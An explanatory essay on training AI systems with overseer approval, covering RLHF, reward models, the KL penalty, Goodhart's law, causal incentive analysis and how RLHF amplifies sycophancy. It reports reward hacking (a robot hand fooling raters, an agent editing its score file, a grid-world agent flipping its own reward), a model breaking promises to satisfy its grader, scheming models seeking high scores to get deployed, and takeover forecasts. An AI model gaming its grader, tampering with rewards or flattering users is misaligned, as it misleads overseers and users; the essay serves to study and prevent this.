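# When overseer approval tracks good outcomes without causing them

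## How overseer approval is used to train AI systems

Developers train many AI systems on approval. An overseer, who may be a person, a group or another AI model, rates what a system produces, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works well as long as overseers approve of what developers want. It goes wrong when a system can raise its rating without doing anything more useful, as a robotic hand did in 2017.

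Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a robot hand to grasp an object by having human raters compare pairs of short video clips and pick the one that looked closer to a grasp. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be grasping. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure to the raters' view of the three-dimensional scene on a flat screen, where a hand in front of an object looks the same as a hand around it.

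Approval is the rating an overseer gives. The outcome is what the action brings about, judged by what the designers want. The hand earned approval without grasping anything. More careful raters would not have helped, because the clips did not contain the information they needed. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth, but someone had to notice the trick first.

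### Why developers use approval at all

An alternative is to write the goal as a reward function, a formula that turns behaviour into a score. For many goals this is hard, even when anyone can recognise success. The same OpenAI post compares two ways of teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers spent two hours writing a formula, which multiplied a measure of backward roll by a term that grew with height and a couple of smaller quantities. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than a robot trained on about 900 human choices between clips, which took an evaluator less than an hour.

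A slightly wrong formula can also do harm. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a game-playing agent that prioritised collecting reward signals over other measures of success. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* cites this danger as a reason to let people without technical training teach a system by judging it. Human judgement also lets developers train for behaviour that the built-in score does not reward. In the racing game Enduro, OpenAI's researchers trained an agent to keep level with the other cars, even though the game gave points for passing them.

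The case for using approval is even stronger with language models, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out that what people want from such a model is often implicit. Results are also hard to measure, since advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove good or bad, and the person who received it may never report back.

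Developers also train models to imitate good examples, but imitation ties a model to the skill of whoever wrote the examples. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, a model that learns from its own graded attempts is limited instead by how well the reward distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. In approval-based training, that limit is the overseer's ability to recognise good work.

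### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train AI systems on ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that RLHF could train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using the choices of non-experts. Other researchers later applied it to language models. RLHF has three steps, which developers usually repeat several times.

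To train a chatbot, for example, developers start with a model that can already write because it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, and here an action is an answer. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.

They then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how much an overseer would approve of an answer. People are too slow to rate everything a policy tries: during the hour or less that the evaluator spent on the backflip, the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and a common fitting rule assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

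P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two behaviours have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50%. If one scores higher by 1, the chance that the rater will prefer it is about 73%, and if it scores higher by 2, about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Raters who cannot tell a robotic hand grasping an object from one held in front of the camera will choose each about half the time, so the reward model gives both the same score. Training then rewards both equally, and holding the hand in front of the camera is presumably easier to discover by chance.

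In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This may add less new ability than expected. *What Broke & Why* measured the effect at its own scale and found that the share of problems its model solved on the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Training had mostly made the model choose its best-scoring approach more reliably, and it would do the same if that approach were a trick.

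No step of this pipeline measures the outcome, so it affects training only to the extent that raters can see it and care about it. Casper and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of RLHF, one that no improvement within the method fully removes, because the reward model learns from what people approve of and a policy can exploit any difference between that and what is good. Their examples include models that sound confident when they are wrong, and sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy.

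### The KL penalty

Developers have a standard brake on the last step. They keep a copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy's answers become less like the reference model's. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the policy and average how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale. The policy then trains to maximise

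reward model's score − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where β sets the strength of the brake. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on language model training, derives what the ideal policy under this rule looks like. It takes the probability the reference model gave to each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one.

How often the trained model gives a high-scoring answer can depend heavily on β. Suppose the reference model produces a trick answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model scores it 2 points above every other answer. With β at 1, training raises the odds of the trick about sevenfold, and it still makes up less than one answer in a hundred. With β at 0.25, the odds rise nearly three-thousandfold, and the trick makes up about three answers in four. The same would happen to an answer that deserved its 2 extra points, because the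 penalty limits how far training can push the policy towards high-scoring answers, whatever the reason for their scores.

The reason for holding back is that a reward model is only a rough guide. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that its scores are at best correlated with how well a model serves its users, so hard training on them first improves the model and then makes it worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This is good evidence that policies exploit the quirks of a particular reward model. The experiment cannot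 detect the problem of the robotic hand, though, because a trick that fools the raters would raise the scores from both reward models.

The first researchers to apply RLHF to language models chose a target distance and let a controller raise or lower β, the strength of the KL penalty, to hold the policy near it. Later developers moved to a small fixed β, and some now use no penalty. Lambert reports that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out, and that a team training agents to use a computer terminal set β to zero because a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. These recipes are mostly for training in which an automatic check, such as a program's tests, replaces the reward model. Lambert considers such checks much less prone to over-optimisation, but that reasoning does not apply to training on opinions.

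### Changing the overseer's help, or what earns the reward

Raters can judge a short answer about cooking unaided, but they do much worse on harder material. In a study by Saunders and colleagues (2022), cited by Casper and colleagues, people who checked a model's summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help overseers judge work they could not judge well unaided, for instance by having another model point out errors. These methods still use overseer approval to train the AI system, but they try to make that approval better informed.

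Developers can also change what they reward, and there are three main designs. The robotic hand can illustrate all of them.

Outcome-based training rewards results instead of an overseer's impression of the work. The developers of the hand might put a sensor under the object and give reward only when the sensor stops detecting its weight. For a programming task, developers might run the finished program against a set of tests. The reward is accurate only if the sensor or the tests capture what the designers wanted.

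In process-based supervision, the overseer evaluates each step of the work. For a hand grasping an object, the overseer might give separate ratings for approaching the object, opening the fingers and closing them around it. For a mathematics problem, a rater or a model scores each line of the solution, so a correct answer reached by a bad argument does not earn full marks.

In approval of actions, the overseer rates a proposed action by how useful it seems likely to be, without seeing its results. The robot hand's controller would submit a planned movement, and the overseer would rate the plan. The rating would not depend on how the scene later looked on camera, so a misleading picture could not raise it. But the overseer has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one in advance.

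### Why the question matters now

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, links the warning to training. Field reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary patch, because it rewards an AI system for a high score and does not teach it to help people. As systems grow more complex, they learn to game the grading.

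Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's estimate that a takeover in the next three years is "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A takeover here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and people cannot stop them. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days later, summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models. Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

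These are one researcher's forecasts, and other experts would give different numbers. The claim about training is easier to test. Christiano also said in Toronto that systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A few months earlier, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) had measured something similar in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

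Researchers made two copies of each snapshot of a model and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated overseer that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model followed its developers' preferences, it would break the promise more often when the documents described leadership as favoring finishing. The late snapshot showed the opposite pattern. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training.

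The result comes from unfinished models, and the strength of the trend varied across the researchers' other tests. It is still relevant to any system trained for approval. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model pursuing the grader's judgement and one pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A developer therefore cannot tell from high ratings alone which of the two training has produced.

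## The causal links between actions, outcomes and approval

An action can earn the same rating in several ways, and a causal graph helps distinguish them. Each point in the graph represents a variable, and an arrow from one point to another means that changing the first can change the second.

In approval-based training, the causal graph starts with an action, such as writing a summary. The action affects the outcome, which here is how well the summary informs its readers, and the outcome affects the evidence the overseer sees. That evidence shapes the overseer's beliefs, and the overseer judges the summary based on those beliefs and their own preferences. A form or a program then records the rating. Everything between the action and the recorded rating makes up the approval channel.

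Actions can affect the rating through their outcomes, but they can also affect the approval channel directly. Without this second link, a policy could raise its rating only by producing a better outcome.

### Three paths to approval

The outcome path runs from the action to a better outcome, then to evidence of that outcome, and then to the rating. A robotic hand that really grasps an object earns approval this way.

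On the appearance path, an action affects approval by changing what the overseer sees, not by changing the outcome. For example, a robot hand can hover between the camera and an object so that it appears to grasp it. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a summary that sounds credible and gets positive feedback although it misses key points.

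On the influence path, the system raises approval by changing the overseer or the record. A content recommender might put its users in a mood in which they click "like" more often, and a programming agent might edit the file that holds its score. We can distinguish influence from appearance by asking how a fresh overseer with an untouched rating form would rate the same evidence. If the approval came from appearance, as with the credible summary, this person would be fooled too. If the rating would drop instead, the system must have changed the original overseer or the record.

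*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes tampering with the information that a reward function receives from tampering with the reward function itself. It illustrates the second with a small grid world. The designers want an agent to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and collect everything.

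Designers cannot simply remove the unwanted causal links. As Ward and colleagues point out, people have to observe behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the behaviour can influence them. This is true even if the system acts only once.

### Observing approval and forcing it up

Good outcomes tend to raise approval, so ratings give a developer some information about outcomes. But raising the ratings does not necessarily improve the outcomes.

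In the mathematics of causation, every variable has a formula whose inputs are its direct causes and some element of chance. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the formula for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other formulas unchanged. Approval is not an input to the formula for the outcome, so if someone raises approval directly, say by editing the record, the outcome does not change.

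Suppose three policies each write a report, spending 2, 4 and 6 hours respectively. Each splits its time equally between content (*w* hours) and presentation (*p* hours). The outcome is *w*. The overseer notices polish more easily than substance, so approval is *w* + 2*p*. The first three rows of the table give the results, and the last two show other ways to spend six hours.

| Plan | Work | Presentation | Outcome | Approval |
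|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, split equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 hours, split equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 hours, split equally | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 hours, all presentation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 hours, all work | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Among the three original policies, approval and outcome are perfectly correlated, so a developer who sees an approval of 9 can correctly infer an outcome of 3. But if someone changes all three recorded ratings to 9, the outcomes remain 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. The expected outcome is therefore 3 given approval = 9, but 2 given do(approval = 9).

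An optimiser that can divide six hours however it likes will spend all of them on presentation, because each hour moved from work to presentation loses one point of approval and gains two. Approval reaches 12 and the outcome falls to 0. The outcome had always been a third of the approval before, so the developer would have expected an outcome of 4. The plan the developer would want, six hours of work, gets no more approval than the mediocre four-hour report.

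More ratings of the same three policies would not have exposed the problem. Each policy splits its time equally between work (*w*) and presentation (*p*), so the formulas *w* + 2*p*, 2*w* + *p* and 3*w* all predict approvals of 3, 6 and 9. If 3*w* were the right formula, approval would be safe to optimise. To find out which formula is right, the developer has to vary work and presentation separately and see how the rating changes.

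*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true goal over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy achieves the true goal less well than the base policy does. In one example, a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. If the base policy is an equal mix of the three report-writers, the average outcome is 2, so the optimiser's 0 counts as reward hacking despite the perfect correlation.

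Laidlaw and colleagues propose a variant of the KL penalty, with the base policy as the reference model. It compares how often the two policies reach each situation as well as what they do there, and it measures the difference with the chi-squared divergence. In four realistic settings, including RLHF, this prevented reward hacking better than the usual method. It would also stop the optimiser from putting all six hours into presentation, since no base policy does that. But it would also rule out the best plan in the table, which puts all six hours into work, because no base policy does that either. The penalty depends on how unusual the behaviour is, regardless of the path by which it earned approval.

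### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and a fix for one may not work for another. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, choosing high scores also favors errors that raise the score. When the goal and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a basketball team on height alone, and treats it as the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because a statistician who knows the size of the error can correct for it. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but in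 this simple model high scorers are still better than average.

That reassurance depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If a few bad answers receive enormously inflated ratings, hard optimisation will tend to find them.

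In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A reward model can fail in the same way on text unlike anything its raters judged.

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. In the simplest version, metric manipulation, a teacher changes students' grades without improving their learning. The regulator can also break the link by fixing a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, or a shared cause of both. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, scores on two tests may both rise while each predicts the other less well.

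Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. One type is the cobra effect, in which the regulator ties an incentive to the metric and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant. It is named after a story from colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

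All four Goodhart effects can occur in approval-based training. Raters make random mistakes, which is regressional, and reward models meet unfamiliar text, which is extremal. The appearance and influence paths best fit the cobra effect, because developers usually do not inflate ratings themselves. They train a policy on the ratings, and the policy finds a cause of approval that they overlooked, such as presentation. This is adversarial even without hostility towards the overseer, because the term requires only that the policy's reward differ from the designers' goal.

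In the hours example, optimizing a reward model that had learned *w* + 2*p* exactly would still mean spending all six hours on presentation. The example also looks extremal, since nobody had seen a report that was all presentation, but the failure doesn't require any error in the reward model. Predicting approval more accurately helps with noise and unfamiliar cases, but not when overseers approve of the wrong thing.

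Manheim argues in a follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, that caution protects less well against causal mistakes than against regressional and extremal ones. A careful developer can optimise less, or check the results before moving into unfamiliar conditions. But if everyone involved misunderstands the causal links, their checks and forecasts will contain the same error. Manheim expected such mistakes to appear mainly after deployment, because researchers specify their test worlds so well.

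### A learner that pressed the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) describes a very small test world in which a simulated dog must decide when to go for a walk and whether to wear a coat. Air pressure determines the likely weather. The dog can't see the pressure, only a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high". The dog earns 8 points for going out without a coat in sunshine and loses 8 for doing so in rain. It loses 1 point for each turn it spends waiting or pressing the button.

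The chance of sun is 82% when the barometer reads high without a press of the button, but 50% after a press, because the button doesn't affect the weather. The best strategy is therefore to wait for the barometer to rise by itself and then leave without a coat.

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C is on-policy, meaning it learns only from experience generated by its current policy. It found the best strategy in all ten runs and averaged 4.15 points. DQN is off-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the best policy using stored experience from any policy. In all ten runs, it learned to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, averaging 2.05 points. DQN stopped making this mistake when Ashton let the algorithms see the pressure directly.

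Ashton suggests that DQN's memory caused the trouble. The stored experiences did not include the previous action, so the memory mixed the good walks that followed genuine high readings with the disappointing ones that followed a press. This is a hypothesis, and DQN and A2C differ in other ways too. Ashton also used the default settings for both, and was unsure whether A2C's success would carry over to other problems.

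DQN pressed the button even though doing so lowered its reward, which was the dog's actual comfort on the walk. In approval-based training, the reward is closer to the barometer reading, so even a learner that understood the situation perfectly would have a good reason to press. A2C, which did well here by following its reward, would presumably learn to press too. Although better causal learning can correct a policy that mistakes a sign of success for a cause of it, it cannot fix a reward that is based on the sign.

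### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

Researchers add decisions and rewards to the causal graph to find out which variables a policy has an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which a square marks the agent's decision, a diamond marks the reward it maximises, and circles mark everything else. Arrows into the square show what the agent can observe when it decides. The arrows may not form a loop.

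An agent has an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, on a variable X if it can change its reward by way of X. The formal definition uses a thought experiment. Take an agent that already follows an optimal policy. Set X to the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while the agent's real decision continues to have all its other effects. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some *d* changes the expected reward in some situation that the agent may face:

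E[reward, with X as *d* would have made it] ≠ E[reward]

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the lecturer has no control incentive on it because the decision cannot change it. Under earlier definitions, which did not require that the agent be able to affect the variable, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

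A diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the decision through X to the reward. Here, "allows" means that at least some choice of formulas creates the incentive.

In the graph of approval, the outcome passes this test, as designers would hope, but so do the evidence, the overseer's beliefs and preferences, and the recording mechanism. Ward and colleagues note that giving the overseer an assistant leaves all of these on a path to the reward and puts the assistant on one too. The same kind of analysis supports an incentive theorem for MONA, a method that combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval.

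The test uses only the arrows, so it cannot measure the strength of an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Agent Incentives*. In the hours example, suppose an hour of presentation added half a point of approval instead of two. The diagram would not change, and presentation would still carry a control incentive, because extra polish would still raise the rating. But an hour of work would now add more approval than an hour of presentation, so the optimiser would spend all six hours working. It switches to presentation only when presentation adds more approval per hour than work, so a developer has to measure both effects to know which the optimiser will choose.

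### Rewarding only the permitted paths

If an action can increase reward through a harmful path, designers can try to change the reward so that this path no longer affects it. *Agent Incentives* applies this to a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and could get more of them by changing its users' opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the users' original preferences. Changing a user's opinions would then not increase the reward, but finding posts that suit the user still would.

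Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. Designers first identify the delicate variables, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage through deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be one. Training then computes the reward as if each delicate variable had the value it would have had under some default action, so the agent's real action affects the reward only through paths that don't pass through those variables.

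The paper demonstrates the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary optimiser does so to get the 10 points. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the agent's actions could not move the person, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, but it has no incentive to cause the fall.

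The same approach could apply to the report-writing optimiser. If the reward calculation fixes presentation at a default of three hours, every plan earns *w* + 6. The best plan is then to work for all six hours, which gives an outcome of 6.

To do this, however, the developer must draw the right graph and decide which variables are delicate, a choice that Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. For example, a clear layout may help readers as well as impress the overseer, so blocking the whole path through presentation would give up any benefit to readers. The developer must also observe the delicate variables, which is hard when these are someone's beliefs, and estimate what they would have been under the default action. Experiments alone cannot supply this estimate for effects that unfold over several steps, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions.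 In the hours example, the developer needs the separate weights of work and presentation, which could not be determined from the three original policies.

A system can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives, which remove such incentives, in a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in the topics they saw. The users' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variables, in this case the users' preferences, can withstand unintended side effects.

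A more direct approach is to penalise the system for changing people's preferences at all. According to Ward and colleagues, this gives the system a new reason to control those preferences so that they stay the same. It might, for example, stop a user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the system no reason either to change preferences or to keep them fixed.

Other fixes can backfire in a similar way, as the grid world with the rocks and diamonds shows. Suppose the agent judges its plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by inflating a later one. If it foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present function would also govern its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. Farquhar and colleagues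 show that several earlier proposals, including this design and decoupled approval, amount to path-specific objectives. In decoupled approval, the overseer rates a different action from the one the agent takes.

### When approval decides what happens

In many settings approval does cause good outcomes. An overseer may have to approve a plan before anyone carries it out, and a veto can prevent a disaster. The graph then needs another arrow, from approval to whether the action happens. In this case, forcing approval up changes the outcome, usually for the worse, because it lets through plans that the overseer would have stopped.

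A gate of this kind improves results by selection. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, for example, a regulator permits only states that score above some threshold. If the metric is the goal plus simple noise, the permitted states are better on average than the rest. The original report-writers are another example. Their average outcome is 2, but if the overseer releases only reports with an approval of at least 6, the average among released reports rises to 2.5.

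Once the policy is trained to pass the gate, raising the threshold can make outcomes worse. Suppose the overseer requires an approval score of at least 10 for reports that take six hours. A report that splits the time equally between real work and presentation scores 9 and fails. A report with six hours of real work scores 6 and also fails. Only reports with at least four hours of presentation pass, and their outcomes cannot exceed 2. A veto works as long as approval still carries information about the outcome, but training the policy to pass the veto can destroy that information.

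Designers therefore want a system to obey a veto without trying to affect how the overseer uses it. In *Agent Incentives*, a system has a response incentive on a variable when every optimal policy changes its decision as the variable changes. A system should have a response incentive on its shutdown button. If it can also earn more reward by keeping people from pressing the button, it has a control incentive on the button too, which designers have to remove by other means.

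Ordinary training ratings have a delayed effect of the same kind. A high rating cannot improve the answer that received it, but it makes similar answers more likely in future. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes training as selection among patterns of computation inside a model, in which patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour gain influence. Developers then test the finished model before deciding whether to release it, which adds another selection step. Approval therefore affects later outcomes, and whether the effect is good or bad depends on which causal path led to the approval.

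### An incentive is not yet a motive

As Everitt and colleagues state in their study of reward tampering, a control incentive in a diagram does not show that a trained model has approval as a goal. A diagram can rule out instrumental goals, meaning things an agent would bring about as a means to reward, but it cannot establish them, because an arrow from one variable to another means only that the second can depend on the first. The actual dependence might be zero, as it would be between presentation and approval if the overseer ignored presentation completely.

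An incentive may exist without affecting a particular system. Carey and colleagues write that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and only by assuming the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem. Training can reward only what a policy tries, and according to *The behavioral selection model*, many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because the models never happened to try them.

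When a policy learns to exploit a path, several motives could explain it. Suppose a model spends all six hours on presentation. It might be a reward-seeker, which polishes its report because it expects polish to score well. It might be a schemer, which has a long-term aim of its own and wants a high score so that developers will deploy it. Or it might have picked up a set of habits that includes polishing reports, with no view about scores. According to *The behavioral selection model*, all three can earn the maximum reward.

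Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, though the same considerations favour several related motives. Habits may not fit a new task, where a model that works out what the grader will reward will do better. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour the more general motives. These arguments are about what training tends to select, and a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that they leave out how a model's own reflection might change its motives, which could matter most.

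The possible motives would lead to different behaviour once circumstances change. If the overseer stops rewarding polish and the model knows it, a reward-seeker should stop polishing, while a model that polishes only out of habit may continue. Developers can also credibly offer the model high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that developers would then try to train the tendency away, whereas a model that wanted to keep its influence after deployment would refuse. Højmark and colleagues ran the first kind of test. The model became more sensitive to its grader during training, although its actions had affected its grade throughout.

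## How small rating biases grow into sycophancy

A model can become sycophantic without any motive to please. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference, and training on its scores makes such answers more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens and how large the effect is.

The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. For example, a user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and add that the answer is probably yes. Agreeing counts as sycophancy. The analysis excludes cases where the model makes the same mistake when the user offers no opinion, because those are ordinary errors.

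### From ratings to scores

Researchers had evidence of the rating bias before they had a theory of its effects. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or that they may share the belief and choose the answer that matches their own view.

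The bias enters training through mixed pairs, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correcting one. (A choice between two agreeing answers can't teach the reward model that agreement is good.) The mixed-pair bias statistic *B* measures how far these comparisons lean towards agreement:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

Here *P* is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in a pair. The average is over pairs of answers from the base policy, which is the model before this round of training. *B* is 0 if raters are evenly split on every pair, and about 0.5 if 62% prefer the agreeing answer on every pair.

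The usual fitting rule for reward models turns these log-odds directly into differences in score. With unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model and raters who really do behave as the rule assumes, *B* equals the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If the rule only roughly describes the raters, the gap is still at least

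B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting preferences on mixed pairs, and δ is how far the true and predicted probabilities stay from 0 and 1. Suppose the probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point. The correction is then about 0.11, so a *B* of 0.5 guarantees a gap of nearly 0.4.

Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without making *B* positive. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer with probability 60%, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 54% of mixed comparisons, but *B* is slightly negative because the fitting rule gives the few bad answers very low scores to match their lopsided losses.

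Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate won't remove the bias either. Raters may favour the user's view whatever it is, so *B* can be positive for prompts that express opposite opinions on the same question.

### From scores to behaviour

In Lambert's formula for the ideal policy under the KL penalty, each answer is weighted by e^(r/β). Let *s* stand for 1/β, the optimisation strength, so that a weaker brake means a larger *s*. (Shapira and colleagues use β for this quantity.) Their central theorem gives the effect of training on any measurable behaviour *g*:

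change in average g = Cov(g, e^(s·r)) / Z

An answer's score is *r*. *Z* is the average of e^(s·r) and Cov is the covariance, both taken over the base policy's answers. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the behaviour tend to have larger values of e^(s·r). Training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour already goes with high reward in the base policy's answers.

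For sycophancy, let *g* be *A*, which equals 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The theorem then becomes a comparison of two groups:

change in the share of agreeing answers = p₁ p₀ (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The base policy gives agreeing answers with probability *p₁* and correcting answers with probability *p₀*. The averages of e^(s·r) within the two groups are *m₁* and *m₀*.

Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the user and score 1.0, while the other 70% correct the user and score 0.5. With an optimisation strength of 2, *m₁* is e², or 7.39, and *m₀* is e, or 2.72. *Z* is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72, or 4.12. The share of answers that agree rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12, or about 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. A reward model would learn this 0.5 gap in score from raters who prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time.

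Even a weaker preference can produce a large change if training optimizes for it strongly enough. This table shows the share of agreeing answers after training from the same base policy.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 34% | 39% | 49% | 76% |
| 62% | 41% | 54% | 76% | 98% |

When *s* is small, the change is approximately *s* × *p₁* × *p₀* × the mean reward gap. In the worked case, this gives 21 percentage points instead of 24. The approximation also shows why a confident base policy is harder to corrupt. If the model almost always corrects a particular mistake, *p₁* is close to zero, so mild training has few agreeing answers to amplify. Strong training can still make them common, as it did with the one-in-a-thousand trick answer.

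With strong optimisation, the type of answer with the higher average score can also become less common, because e^(s·r) gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while a correcting answer scores 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and weak training makes them more common. But at a strength of 1, the occasional high-scoring correction gets enough weight that training reduces sycophancy. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers get very high scores, training can increase sycophancy even when correcting answers have the higher average.

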